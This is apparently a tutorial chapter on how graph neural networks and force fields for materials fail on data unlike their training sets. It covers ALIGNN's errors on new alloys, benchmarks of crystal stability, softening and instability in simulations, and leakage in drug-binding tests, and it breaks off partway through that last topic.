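Screening usually starts with a crystal's formation energy, which is its energy per atom minus the average energy of the same atoms in their pure elements. Suppose an atom has an energy of −3 electronvolts (eV) in pure A and −5 eV in pure B, and the compound AB averages −5 eV per atom. Equal numbers of A and B atoms in their pure elements would average −4 eV, so the formation energy of AB is −5 − (−4) = −1 eV per atom. A negative value means forming the compound releases energy.

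A crystal with a negative formation energy can still be unstable, because its atoms may have less energy as a mixture of other crystals. For example, the atoms of a candidate with three A atoms for each B could instead form AB, with half of the atoms left over as pure A. If AB has a formation energy of −1 per atom and pure A has 0, the mixture averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5. A candidate at −0.45 would therefore tend to break up, while one at −0.52 would not. The lowest energies that known crystals and their mixtures can reach form the convex hull, and a crystal counts as stable if it lies on or below the hull.

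In this example, an error of 0.05 eV per atom is enough to make an unstable crystal look stable. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) tested seven models for this problem. According to Riebesell and colleagues' summary, even models given only a compound's chemical formula predicted formation energies usefully well but did much worse on stability.

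Researchers compute these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method. The method is slow and accounts for up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British supercomputer. The Materials Project, a public database, contains DFT results for about 154,000 crystals.

### How a crystal becomes a graph

A crystal is a small block of atoms that repeats in every direction, so its graph needs only the atoms of one block, with links that also reach into the neighbouring copies. *Atomistic Line Graph Neural Network for Improved Materials Property Predictions* (Choudhary and DeCost, 2021) introduced a GNN called ALIGNN that links each atom to its 12 nearest neighbours, plus any others about as far away as the twelfth. Each atom has features that describe its element, such as electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons) and radius, and each link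 has a length.

ALIGNN also builds a second graph, whose nodes are the bonds. A link joins two bonds that share an atom and stores the angle between them. A silicon atom bonded to four oxygen atoms, for instance, gives four nodes and six links, one for each pair of bonds. The model runs four rounds that each pass messages between bonds and then between atoms, followed by four rounds between atoms only. The readout averages over the atoms, which suits an energy per atom because a block drawn twice as large should give the same value.

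Choudhary and DeCost trained ALIGNN on the June 2018 version of the Materials Project, which had 69,239 crystals. They used 60,000 for training, 5,000 for tuning and 4,239 for testing. The mean absolute error on the test crystals was 0.022 eV per atom, compared with 0.028 to 0.039 for three earlier GNNs and 0.93 for always guessing the average.

### The 2018 model on the 2021 alloys

Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) applied the trained model to newer crystals in *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*. Both creators of ALIGNN took part in the study. The team imagined a search for alloys made only of the first 34 metals in the periodic table, from lithium to barium. Of the 7,800 such alloys in the November 2021 version of the Materials Project, 5,539 were not in the 2018 version.

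They also trained three non-graph models on the same 2018 data, using 90 features calculated from each crystal's formula and structure. The linear forest fits a linear model, then fits a random forest to the residuals. Errors are in eV per atom.

| Model | Error, 2018 test | Error, new alloys | Increase | R squared, new alloys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.022 | 0.297 | 13.5 times | 0.194 |
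| Boosted trees | 0.075 | 0.239 | 3.2 times | 0.582 |
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.382 | 4.3 times | −0.119 |
| Linear forest | 0.108 | 0.327 | 3.0 times | 0.469 |

On the 2018 test, ALIGNN's error was less than a third of the boosted trees' error, but the boosted trees were more accurate on the new alloys. ALIGNN was still more accurate for alloys with formation energies below 0.5 eV per atom. It was no longer more accurate above that level, where its predictions were too low by 0.5 to 3.5 eV per atom. Some of those predictions were negative, so a search that relied on the model would have treated some of the least stable alloys as promising.

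The tests behind the rise from 0.022 to 0.297 differed in material as well as date, because the 2018 test covered all kinds of material and the later one covered only alloys. ALIGNN's error on the alloys in the 2018 database was 0.013, but it had trained on most of them, so its error on the 2018 alloys it hadn't trained on is unknown.

### What the failed alloys had in common

A shortage of training examples for some elements does not seem to explain the errors. Li and colleagues found few alloys of potassium, rubidium or caesium in the 2018 data, yet the errors on new alloys of these metals were small. Across the 34 metals, the rank correlation between the number of training alloys containing a metal and the error was only 0.06.

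Unfamiliar symmetry did not explain the failure either. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups by symmetry. Space group 187 had only 15 alloys in the 2018 data, but ALIGNN predicted the 538 new ones well. It also did reasonably well on 1,045 new alloys in space group 38, although it had trained on only 4 and the new alloys' energies lay far outside their range. The failures were mostly alloys of three metals in space group 71.

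ALIGNN's errors were already large for alloys with formation energies between 0.5 and 1 eV per atom, and for alloys above 1 its predictions fell well short of the highest energies it had trained on. The errors therefore don't seem to come only from the difficulty models often have with values beyond those in their training data, though few of the 2018 alloys had formation energies above 1.

The pattern appeared when Li and colleagues considered all 90 features together using UMAP, a method that draws crystals on a flat map so that those with similar features are close together. Most of the badly predicted alloys formed a cluster far from any training alloy. Compared with the training alloys, their atoms had fewer neighbours, and the distances to those neighbours varied much more. A simpler linear projection showed no clear groups.

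The previous section suggested comparing the number of neighbours per node before using a model on new graphs. This shift changed the lengths of ALIGNN's links, and counting them would probably not have revealed it, because the model gives every atom at least 12 links however few close neighbours it has.

These alloys may come from a problem that Riebesell and colleagues found in the October 2022 version of the Materials Project. That version contained many three-element compounds in space group 71 whose relaxation had stopped too early. In relaxation, a DFT program moves the atoms step by step until the energy stops falling, so stopping early left these compounds with much too high an energy. They match the alloys ALIGNN failed on, although the connection is an inference from the two descriptions. If it is right, many of the failures involved atomic arrangements that nobody would try to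 make. They would still be failures, because ALIGNN was given each distorted structure and predicted an energy far from the DFT value for that structure.

Choudhary and DeCost used the 2018 version to compare ALIGNN directly with earlier models. By then the Materials Project had published a newer version, in February 2021. Testing on crystals found only in the newer version would have provided a temporal test using already published data, though it is not known whether that version included the alloys on which predictions failed.

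### Disagreement among models as a warning

Researchers searching for new materials need to know which predictions may be wrong before anyone calculates the true energies. Li and colleagues found that disagreement between models can provide this warning. They compared ALIGNN's prediction for each new alloy with those of the other three models, and the alloys fell into two groups. ALIGNN and the boosted trees differed by an average of 0.07 eV per atom in one group and 0.69 eV per atom in the other.

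This works because models trained on the same data make similar predictions where that data is plentiful, but extrapolate differently elsewhere. The check also adds little computing time. Training ALIGNN took 28 hours on a GPU and 224 hours on CPUs, while the simpler models took about a minute.

A single model's uncertainty was a weaker sign of error. Li and colleagues measured how much the trees in the random forest disagreed about each alloy, and their disagreement was only moderately related to the true error. Every threshold they tried flagged many alloys that the forest had predicted well and missed many that it had predicted badly. A later section compares scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including those in the MOOD benchmark.

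Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Models trained on the same database can share its biases. In a later study by some of the same researchers, described below, every model overestimated the energies of compounds containing hydrogen or fluorine.

Running DFT on the candidates a model recommends reveals crystals it wrongly called stable, but not stable crystals it wrongly rejected. To find those, a lab would also have to run DFT on some rejected candidates, and the ones on which models disagree most are a sensible choice.

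### Repairing a model with 50 new examples

Retraining hardly helped on the Bitcoin data, which contained few of the new illicit payments. Materials researchers are in a better position because they can calculate the energy of any crystal they choose, but they have to decide which ones to calculate first.

Li and colleagues tested this with the random forest, which is much faster to retrain than ALIGNN. They added some of the new alloys, with their true energies, to the 2018 training data and measured the error on the new alloys again:

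- Without any new alloys, the error was 0.382 eV per atom.
- With 50 alloys picked at random, it fell to 0.27.
- With 50 alloys picked at random from the island on the UMAP map, it fell to 0.13. Random picks from all the new alloys needed five times as many to reach this level.
- Picking the alloys on which the three simpler models disagreed most worked slightly better still. It came close to the result of picking the alloys with the largest true errors, which a real search could not know in advance.

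Adding alloys beyond the first 50, about 1% of the 5,539 new ones, reduced the error only slightly, so Li and colleagues recommend doing further calculations on other kinds of material.

This result probably depends on how alike the failed alloys were. Most of them were in one cluster, so training the random forest on a few improved its predictions for the rest. New crystals that differed from the training data in many ways would need more labels. The study did not repeat the experiment with ALIGNN, so it is unknown whether 50 alloys would also be enough to correct a neural network.

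When new calculations are impossible, a different model can help a little. The linear forest did better than the random forest on the new alloys because linear models can extrapolate beyond the training data, while a tree's predictions stay within the range of its training values. Training on materials other than the target alloys also mattered, since the boosted trees and the linear forest both did about as badly as the random forest when Li and colleagues trained them on the 2018 alloys alone.

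### Most held-out materials are not hard

These results suggested that models fail easily on new materials. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They created more than 700 tests from three databases, JARVIS (76,000 crystals), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about 1 million). For each test, they removed from the training data all crystals with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain symmetry, and then tested models on the removed crystals.

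Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R squared above 0.95 for 85% of the removed elements, and boosted trees did for 68%. ALIGNN's R squared was above 0.95 for every removed space group. If space group 71 was among these tests, as seems likely from the number of such crystals in the 2021 database, the symmetry itself did not cause the 2022 failures. Other space groups contain crystals of almost the same shape, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry.

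However, an R squared of 0.95 is a loose standard for judging stability. Formation energies in the 2018 database had a standard deviation of 1.07 eV per atom, so an R squared of 0.95 means a typical error of √0.05 × 1.07 = 0.24 eV per atom. That is several times the margin that often separates stable from unstable crystals.

ALIGNN and the tree models can handle an element they have never seen because they receive its chemical properties, and those of a removed metal fall between those of other metals. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of each crystal, treats each element's name as an unrelated word, and it did worst on most of the removed elements. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) reports a similar advantage for physical properties over one-hot encoding, which represents each element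 by a 1 at its own position in a list of zeros and so makes iron no more similar to cobalt than to oxygen.

Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. ALIGNN's R squared was below zero for hydrogen and fluorine compounds. The model overestimated the energies of most hydrogen and oxygen compounds, so its errors were partly systematic. Its predictions for oxygen compounds still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies, so it could rank those compounds by energy. Li and colleagues traced the errors for all three elements mainly to chemistry rather than to unusual crystal shapes.

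### What makes a material unlike the training data

To explain why some tests were hard, Li and colleagues distinguished two ways in which test crystals can be new. They call a test set statistically out of distribution if some property, such as the elements present, has a different distribution from the training data. They call it representationally out of distribution if its crystals also lie outside the region that training crystals occupy when the model's full description of each crystal is taken into account. To find that region, they drew a UMAP map and checked how densely training crystals surrounded each test crystal. These are some of the results:

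| Crystals removed from training | Database | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Any element in row 5 of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium compounds | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen compounds | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen compounds | OQMD | 13% |

For the oxygen compounds, R squared was above 0.9 inside the region and close to 0 outside it. The 2022 alloys fit the same explanation, because the ones ALIGNN got wrong formed a separate cluster. The method is imperfect for individual crystals, though, since some in sparse areas had small errors and some in dense areas had large ones.

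The distinction also affects whether more data helps. When Li and colleagues trained ALIGNN on larger samples, its error on crystals with five or more elements kept falling, since most of them were inside the region covered by the training data. Its error on OQMD's hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from about 10,000 to 1 million crystals without hydrogen. The larger training sets seem to have fitted the model more closely to chemistry that does not apply to hydrogen, but the exact cause is unknown. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the error on held-out crystals without hydrogen kept falling.

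### Deciding which crystals count as new

In 2022, Li and colleagues counted an alloy as new if its entry in the 2021 database had no identifier from 2018. This rule is easy to apply, but a new entry can be a near copy of an old one. Riebesell and colleagues used a stricter rule for Matbench Discovery, their benchmark for finding stable crystals. It treats two crystals as the same if they have the same arrangement of sites and the same element on each kind of site, even if the distances between atoms differ, because relaxation should bring both to the same structure.

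Their test crystals came from an earlier search, in which researchers replaced some elements in Materials Project crystals with chemically similar ones and calculated the energies of the new crystals with DFT. They did this five times, each time adding the stable results to the starting pool, so the later crystals tend to be further from the originals. Riebesell and colleagues removed test crystals that matched a Materials Project crystal or a lower-energy crystal in the test set, which reduced the set from 257,487 crystals to 215,488. ALIGNN's F1 was 0.565 before the removal and 0.567 after, so near copies had not inflated its score.

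The benchmark also mimics a real search. A model is given only the unrelaxed structure, because relaxing it would require the DFT calculation that the model is meant to avoid. The model must predict whether the relaxed crystal would lie on or below the convex hull of the Materials Project, which 15.3% of the test crystals do.

### Accuracy on new crystals in 2025 and 2026

The table shows results from *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) and from the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in November 2026. Errors are in eV per atom.

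| Model | Added | Training data | F1 | Precision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2022 | Materials Project | 0.333 | 0.241 | 0.148 |
| ALIGNN | 2023 | Materials Project | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.093 |
| eSEN-30M-MP | 2025 | Materials Project | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.033 |
| EquiformerV3+DeNS-MP | 2026 | Materials Project | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.029 |
| EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM | 2026 | Materials Project and two larger sets | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.018 |
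| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 2026 | Materials Project and three other sets | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.017 |

The last four models also learn the forces on atoms, so they can relax a crystal before predicting its energy. The next section covers such models. The top-ranked model's error on new crystals is lower than ALIGNN's 0.022 on its random test in 2021, but the energies in this test vary much less. Always guessing the average gives an error of 0.124 on this test, compared with 0.93 on ALIGNN's.

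The two EquiformerV3 models have the same design and size, so the rise in F1 from 0.863 to 0.931 came mostly from the extra data. In the 2024 tests, more data had made predictions for hydrogen compounds worse, but the added data contained no hydrogen. The extra data here cover what the Materials Project lacked. Riebesell and colleagues found that every model in their first round predicted that too many crystals were stable. They suspect this happened because the Materials Project contains unusually many stable crystals, and they expected data with more high-energy crystals to help. ALIGNN's errors on the 2021 alloys were in the same direction.

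The leaderboard may still overestimate how well these models would do on very different materials. Swapping one element for a similar one is the kind of change that models handled well in the 2024 tests, so many of the test crystals may lie inside the training region. The benchmark's main score also pools all five rounds of substitution, which could hide a decline in the later ones. Because Riebesell and colleagues removed only crystals that match the Materials Project, a model trained on other databases is tested fairly only if its developers also removed matching crystals from those databases.

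Combining several copies of a model adds little accuracy. In *ILMlip*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) found that a committee of five raised F1 by only 0.009 and took five times as much computation. Disagreement between models of different designs may be more useful as a warning that a prediction could be wrong. In the 2025 results, the force-based models were all wrong at once on only about 4% of the examples.

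Tests on other databases show larger gaps. Lee, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGNN 2.0*, trained a new version of ALIGNN separately on JARVIS and OQMD. The model trained on JARVIS had an error of 0.028 on JARVIS test crystals and 0.106 on OQMD. Training on OQMD gave an error of 0.012 on OQMD test crystals and 0.088 on JARVIS. Part of the increase is concept shift, because the two databases use different versions of DFT and so give the same crystal different energies. Subtracting a constant from the predictions barely helped, so the difference must vary between compounds.

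The choice of training data now matters a great deal for alloys, the materials ALIGNN failed on. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) compared how well force-based models predict the stability of alloys in another database, AFLOW. Models trained on OMat24, one of the larger sets in the table above, had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.92, as did MACE-MPA. The other models, trained on the Materials Project, scored between 0.45 and 0.74.

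## Simulating atoms in arrangements unlike the training data

The best models on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard predict both the energy of a crystal and the forces on its atoms. Researchers call such a model a machine-learned force field and use it mainly to simulate how atoms move, for example when a metal melts or an ion crosses a battery. In a simulation, the predicted forces determine the next arrangement of atoms the model receives. Its errors can therefore lead to arrangements unlike its training data, even in a material it was trained on.

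### How a force field runs a simulation

The input is the element and position of every atom. Most force fields are GNNs that link each pair of atoms closer than a cutoff, often 5 or 6 ångströms (Å). A carbon–carbon bond is about 1.5 Å long. After message passing, the readout adds up one energy per atom, and the force on atom i is the rate at which the total energy falls as that atom moves:

$$E = \sum_i E_i, \qquad F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

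The simulation program moves the atoms according to these forces for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), gets new forces from the model, and repeats. A simulation of 0.1 nanoseconds takes 100,000 steps. DFT can also compute the forces, but it is too slow for long simulations.

If two bonded atoms have energy ½kx² when their bond is stretched by x, the force pulling them back is kx. A model that has learned 0.8k instead of k predicts forces that are 20% too weak. In a simulation, the bond then vibrates at √0.8 = 0.89 times the right frequency and, with the same energy, stretches 1/√0.8 = 1.12 times as far. If the training data contain few bonds stretched that far, the model's next predictions may be even less accurate. In bad cases, bonds that should hold break, or the atoms fly apart.

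### Forces that are too weak away from equilibrium

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found this kind of error in three general-purpose force fields. M3GNet had trained on about 188,000 structures from the Materials Project, and CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 on 1.58 million. These were mostly snapshots from DFT relaxations, so most of them lie near equilibrium and have small forces. Deng and colleagues compared the models with DFT on other kinds of arrangement:

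| Property | Cases | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces | Too low in all but a few cases |
| Energy of a missing, extra or misplaced atom | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | Too low in over 90% |
| Energy barrier for a magnesium ion to change sites | About 470 paths | Mostly too low |
| Forces at 1,000 K | 1,000 compounds | Too weak in over 90% |

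Graph neural networks that simulate atoms can show softening, meaning that the predicted energy rises too gently as the atoms move away from equilibrium. The cause is covariate shift, since the physics is the same but these arrangements are rare in the training data.

On the magnesium barriers, the average error was 0.30 eV for MACE, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet. The rate at which ions cross a barrier is proportional to e^(−barrier/kT), where kT is 0.026 eV at room temperature. Underestimating a barrier by 0.30 eV therefore makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high, which could make a poor battery material look excellent.

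For the last test, Deng and colleagues took ten arrangements of each compound from a simulation and fitted a line to the predicted forces plotted against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 means no softening. CHGNet had a slope of 0.859 on one lithium compound, so its predicted forces for that compound were about 14% too weak.

### What a little extra data corrects

If all forces are too weak by the same fraction, multiplying the model's energy by one constant can correct them all. Deng and colleagues fitted this constant for the lithium compound using DFT forces from a single high-energy arrangement. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Adjusting all the model's weights on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

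One example removed most of the softening but only about an eighth of the error. Across the 1,000 compounds, rescaling would remove about 15% of the error. The preprint's abstract says that one extra data point fixes the softening, but the abstract of the journal version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, does not repeat this claim. However, *Targeted fine-tuning of machine-learning interatomic potentials for phonons and phase transitions* (Grandel, Benner and George, 2026) reports that as few as ten structures per material substantially improved predictions of vibrations.

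The source of the extra structures matters too. Simulating a new material with the general model, labeling some snapshots with DFT and retraining on them is convenient, but a biased model produces biased snapshots. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and Its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a liquid containing choline chloride and citric acid, using a MACE model trained on solid crystals. They retrained one version once, on 50 snapshots from the original model's simulations. They retrained the other five times, on about ten new snapshots each time, and used the newly corrected model to generate the next batch.

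On 22 separate test structures, the model retrained once and the one corrected repeatedly had almost the same force error, about 0.19 eV/Å. Their energy errors were 10.2 and 5.8 meV per atom, respectively (1 meV is a thousandth of an eV). In simulations, models retrained only on the original model's snapshots produced chemical reactions that do not happen in reality, while the repeatedly corrected ones stayed stable. This was a small test on one liquid, but it shows that models with similar force errors can behave very differently in simulations.

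### Elements, forces and connectivity

Softening concerns the size of the forces. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, separate three kinds of shift, each of which can occur without the others:

- The new system has different elements, different proportions of them or a different number of atoms.
- The forces are larger or smaller than in training, for instance because atoms are squeezed together.
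- The connectivity, meaning the pattern of links that the cutoff produces, is different. A model trained on flat molecules might meet one shaped like a pyramid.

One study tested four large force fields, two of them trained on more than 100 million structures. It counted a structure as shifted if its force, size or connectivity was more than one standard deviation from the training average. Force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on shifted structures. One standard deviation is a low threshold, since about a third of normally distributed training data would exceed it, so errors rose even on fairly ordinary structures.

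MACE-OFF, a version of MACE for organic molecules, also did worse on molecules whose forces were unusually small, so the large errors that naturally come with large forces don't fully explain this. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan also point out that all three shifts can be detected without DFT. A developer can compare chemical formulas and link patterns directly, and estimate the size of the forces with a crude but fast method.

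### Changing the cutoff for each molecule

Their remedy for connectivity shift leaves the model's weights alone and changes the graph. It describes a link pattern by the eigenvalues of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

Here A has a 1 for each linked pair of atoms and a 0 elsewhere, D lists each atom's number of neighbours, and I is the identity matrix. A graph of n atoms has n eigenvalues, all between 0 and 2.

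Suppose three atoms lie in a row, 2 Å apart. A cutoff of 3 Å links only adjacent atoms and gives the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2. A cutoff of 5 Å links all three pairs and gives 0, 1.5 and 1.5. If the eigenvalues average 0, 1.4 and 1.6 in the training data, the squared differences add up to 0.32 for the shorter cutoff and 0.02 for the longer one, so the method uses 5 Å. For MACE-OFF, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan tried ten cutoffs per molecule in this way. The method keeps the chosen cutoff fixed throughout the simulation and adjusts the function that fades out distant neighbours to match it, so the energy stays smooth.

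The method reduced the average force error over 10,000 new molecules only from 26.75 to 26.0 meV/Å. A few molecules improved much more. For one of the most improved, the error fell from 875 to 374 meV/Å, and its simulation remained stable for the full 100 picoseconds instead of 63 on average. The method takes less than a minute per molecule. The small average gain suggests that connectivity causes only a small part of MACE-OFF's errors on new molecules.

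### Retraining on the molecule itself

The other remedy, test-time training, changes the weights for each new molecule with the help of a cheap approximate method. The model has a shared body, which computes representations of the atoms, and two output layers, one for DFT values and one for the cheap method's values. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before release, train the body and the cheap output layer on the cheap method's energies and forces.
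2. Freeze the body and train the DFT output layer on DFT data, so that it has to use the representations learned in the first step.
3. For a new molecule, calculate cheap energies and forces for some of its arrangements. Adjust the body until the cheap output layer predicts them better, keeping that layer's own weights fixed.
4. Use the adjusted body with the DFT output layer to predict energies and forces.

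Suppose the body represents a new arrangement by the single number 1.0. The fast method's layer multiplies it by 1.0 and the DFT layer by 1.2, so the model predicts a DFT energy of 1.2. If the fast method gives an energy of 1.5, retraining moves the body's number towards 1.5 and the DFT prediction towards 1.8. This greatly improves the prediction if the true DFT energy is 1.7, but worsens it if the true energy is 1.1. Retraining helps only when the model errs in the same direction on both tasks. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan prove that, for a simple linear model, retraining helps on some inputs, but they do not prove that it will help on a particular molecule.

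On the same 10,000 molecules, test-time training lowered the force error of the GNN GemNet-T from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å. The error on familiar molecules was 12.9 meV/Å, so test-time training closed about 30% of the gap. It also reduced the new DFT data that GemNet-T needed in later retraining to match its accuracy on familiar molecules, from half of the data to 5%.

A harder test used a version trained only on aspirin, benzene and uracil to simulate toluene and naphthalene. Its force error was about 200 meV/Å, and the simulations broke down even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. After test-time training, the error was below 25 meV/Å and the simulations were stable for 100 picoseconds at constant temperature.

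These results needed some DFT data for the new molecules, because the low-compute method was sGDML, which fits a separate small model to each molecule. Each model used about 20 DFT-labelled arrangements in the large test and 50 in the harder one. GFN2-xTB, a simplified quantum calculation, needs no such labels. Test-time training with it reduced the error from 78.3 to 56.6 meV/Å, still more than twice the error of an unadjusted MACE-OFF.

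### Larger training sets in 2026

Training sets have since become larger and more varied. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026) describes OMat24 as about 118 million structures, chosen for variety and largely away from equilibrium. Larger sets help, as the Matbench Discovery scores showed. But *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) notes that most general force fields are still trained mainly on near-equilibrium structures, which makes them less accurate for compressed materials.

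Li, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models, at least five of them trained partly on OMat24, in *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*. They used each model to simulate making glassy iridium oxide by melting a crystal at 4,000 K in a box of fixed size, then cooling it quickly while the box could change size. A DFT simulation gave a density of 10.04 g/cm³, but all eight models gave densities between 1 and 4 g/cm³. With slower cooling, the result was close to a gas.

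Li and colleagues then calculated DFT energies for arrangements from the failed simulations. The DFT energy is lowest at 9 to 10 g/cm³ and rises if the material expands further. In six of the eight models, the predicted energy kept falling, so expansion looked favourable. The other two, UPET and NequIP, had nearly the right energies and forces but badly overestimated the pressure. UPET's forces had an average error of only 0.029 eV/Å and an R squared of 0.998, but its R squared for pressure was −9.6.

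An older, non-graph model fitted specifically to iridium oxide reached a density of 10.20 g/cm³, although its energies and forces were less accurate than those of GRACE, one of the eight models. The older model's energy error grew to about 0.6 eV per atom as the material expanded, which made expansion harder. GRACE's error was only −0.08 eV per atom, but it made expansion easier, so the sign of the error mattered more than its size.

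Some of the expansion may be real, however. The same test on 30 materials gave densities far too low for 19 of them, including table salt. Salt boils at about 1,740 K at normal pressure, so at 4,000 K it should turn into gas when the box can expand, unless the simulation held it under high pressure. The DFT simulation of iridium oxide also started from 3,000 K rather than 4,000 K. The energy and pressure errors are therefore better evidence against the models than the final densities.

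Li and colleagues found two ways to avoid the failure. Retraining UPET with most of the emphasis on pressure gave a density of 10.66. Keeping the box fixed until the material had cooled gave about 10 for all eight models without retraining, partly because the fixed box starts near the density of the crystal.

### Testing by simulation

An average force error does not record which way the errors point relative to the atoms' motion. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, express the rate at which errors change the energy, as DFT would measure it, as

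$$\frac{dH_{\text{DFT}}}{dt} = \sum_i v_i \cdot \left(F_i^{\text{model}} - F_i^{\text{DFT}}\right)$$

where v is an atom's velocity. An error at right angles to the motion adds no energy, while one along it keeps pushing the atom. In a simulated battery interface, Kang and colleagues started the same atoms with the same kinetic energy in two different directions. One direction had an 11.6% larger maximum force error but 36.1% less energy added by the errors.

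This helps to explain why force errors can be a poor guide to stability. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) trained five GNNs on 1,000 arrangements of a 149-atom cadmium selenide particle. Their ranking on 2,000 held-out arrangements did not predict which would remain stable through a nanosecond of simulation. NequIP was stable without additional training examples, and MACE became stable after 34 were added, chosen from arrangements where several copies of the model gave different predictions. PaiNN and Allegro still failed after about 100 additional examples, and SchNet also remained unstable.

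A basic stability test needs no DFT. *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* (2026) simulates a molecule in water for 100,000 steps at 400 K, hotter than most uses, and checks for temperature spikes and bonds that have stretched by more than 0.5 Å. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether total energy stays constant in a simulation that should conserve it. They found that error on held-out data is a better guide to how well a model predicts physical properties among models that pass this test.

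A simulation can also remain stable but give wrong results. *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Liu, Wang and Shen, 2026) examines arrangements of atoms that are stable in DFT but unstable under a model's forces. For one lithium compound, MACE predicted two stable structures where DFT gives only one. Multiplying the model's energy by a positive constant cannot correct this, because the forces still point in the same directions.

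Comparing models does not catch the problem either, although disagreement between models was a useful warning for the 2021 alloys. When two of M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE predicted that an arrangement was unstable in some direction and the third did not, DFT confirmed the instability in only 5 of 56 cases. When all three predicted instability, DFT confirmed it in 5 of 14. Liu and colleagues chose directions in which the models were most likely to predict instability, so these figures do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

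One proposed check takes two DFT calculations. The first gives the forces with the atoms moved 0.01 Å in the direction of the predicted instability, and the second gives them with the atoms moved 0.01 Å the opposite way. If the forces push the atoms back from both sides, the arrangement is stable in that direction and the model is wrong. On 18 new structures, the check rejected 9 of the 12 instabilities that the models had predicted. It took 36 DFT calculations, compared with 780 for testing every direction.

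## Predicting drug binding: a test set that resembled the training set

To check a predicted drug, chemists have to make the molecule and measure it in a laboratory, whereas developers of a force field can check a doubtful prediction with a few DFT calculations. Developers of drug-binding models therefore depend heavily on tests against past measurements. The most common test contained close relatives of many training examples, and models scored well on it partly by recalling those examples.

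### Binding strength and the graph of a pair

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change how it works. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand, the place where it sits a pocket, and the protein and ligand together a complex. The dissociation constant K measures how strongly they bind. It is the concentration of ligand at which half of the protein molecules have one attached, so a lower value means stronger binding. Models usually predict

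$$\text{p}K = -\log_{10} K$$

with K in moles per litre. A ligand with a K of one micromole per litre has a pK of 6, and one with a K of one nanomole per litre has a pK of 9. An error of 1 in pK means that the predicted concentration is wrong by a factor of 10.

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a GNN for this task called GEMS. The ligand's atoms are nodes, and its chemical bonds are links. GEMS adds a node for each amino acid (a building block of the protein) that has an atom within 5 Å of the ligand, and links it to every ligand atom within that distance. The amino acids' features include numbers from language models trained on protein sequences. After message passing, the model combines the nodes' representations with a summary of the whole ligand to predict the pK.

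### How the test came to resemble the training data

The 2020 version of PDBbind, a database of complexes with known three-dimensional structures and binding strengths, has 19,443 entries. The usual test is CASF-2016, a selection of 285 PDBbind complexes covering 57 proteins with five ligands each. *A Geometric Graph-Based Deep Learning Model for Drug-Target Affinity Prediction* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which researchers remove the test complexes from PDBbind, set aside 1,000 others at random for tuning, and train on the rest.

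This removes the test complexes from the training data but leaves similar ones, because researchers often determine the structure of one protein many times, with a slightly different ligand each time. According to *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions*, every protein in the CASF selection also appears in the training data, and so do about 30% of the ligands. The features here are legitimate, unlike those in the Bitcoin data that included later payments, but information still leaks because the test examples resemble the training examples.

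Graber and colleagues measured that resemblance by comparing every test complex with every training complex in three ways:

- The TM score compares the shapes of the two proteins, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- The Tanimoto score compares the ligands. It is roughly the number of chemical fragments they share divided by the number found in either, so 30 shared fragments out of 40 give 0.75.
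- The ligand distance r is the typical distance in ångströms between the atoms of the two ligands after a program has laid one protein over the other.

A training complex counted as too similar if its TM score with a test complex was above 0.8, its pK was within 1 of the test complex's, and

$$\text{Tanimoto} + (1 - r) > 0.8$$

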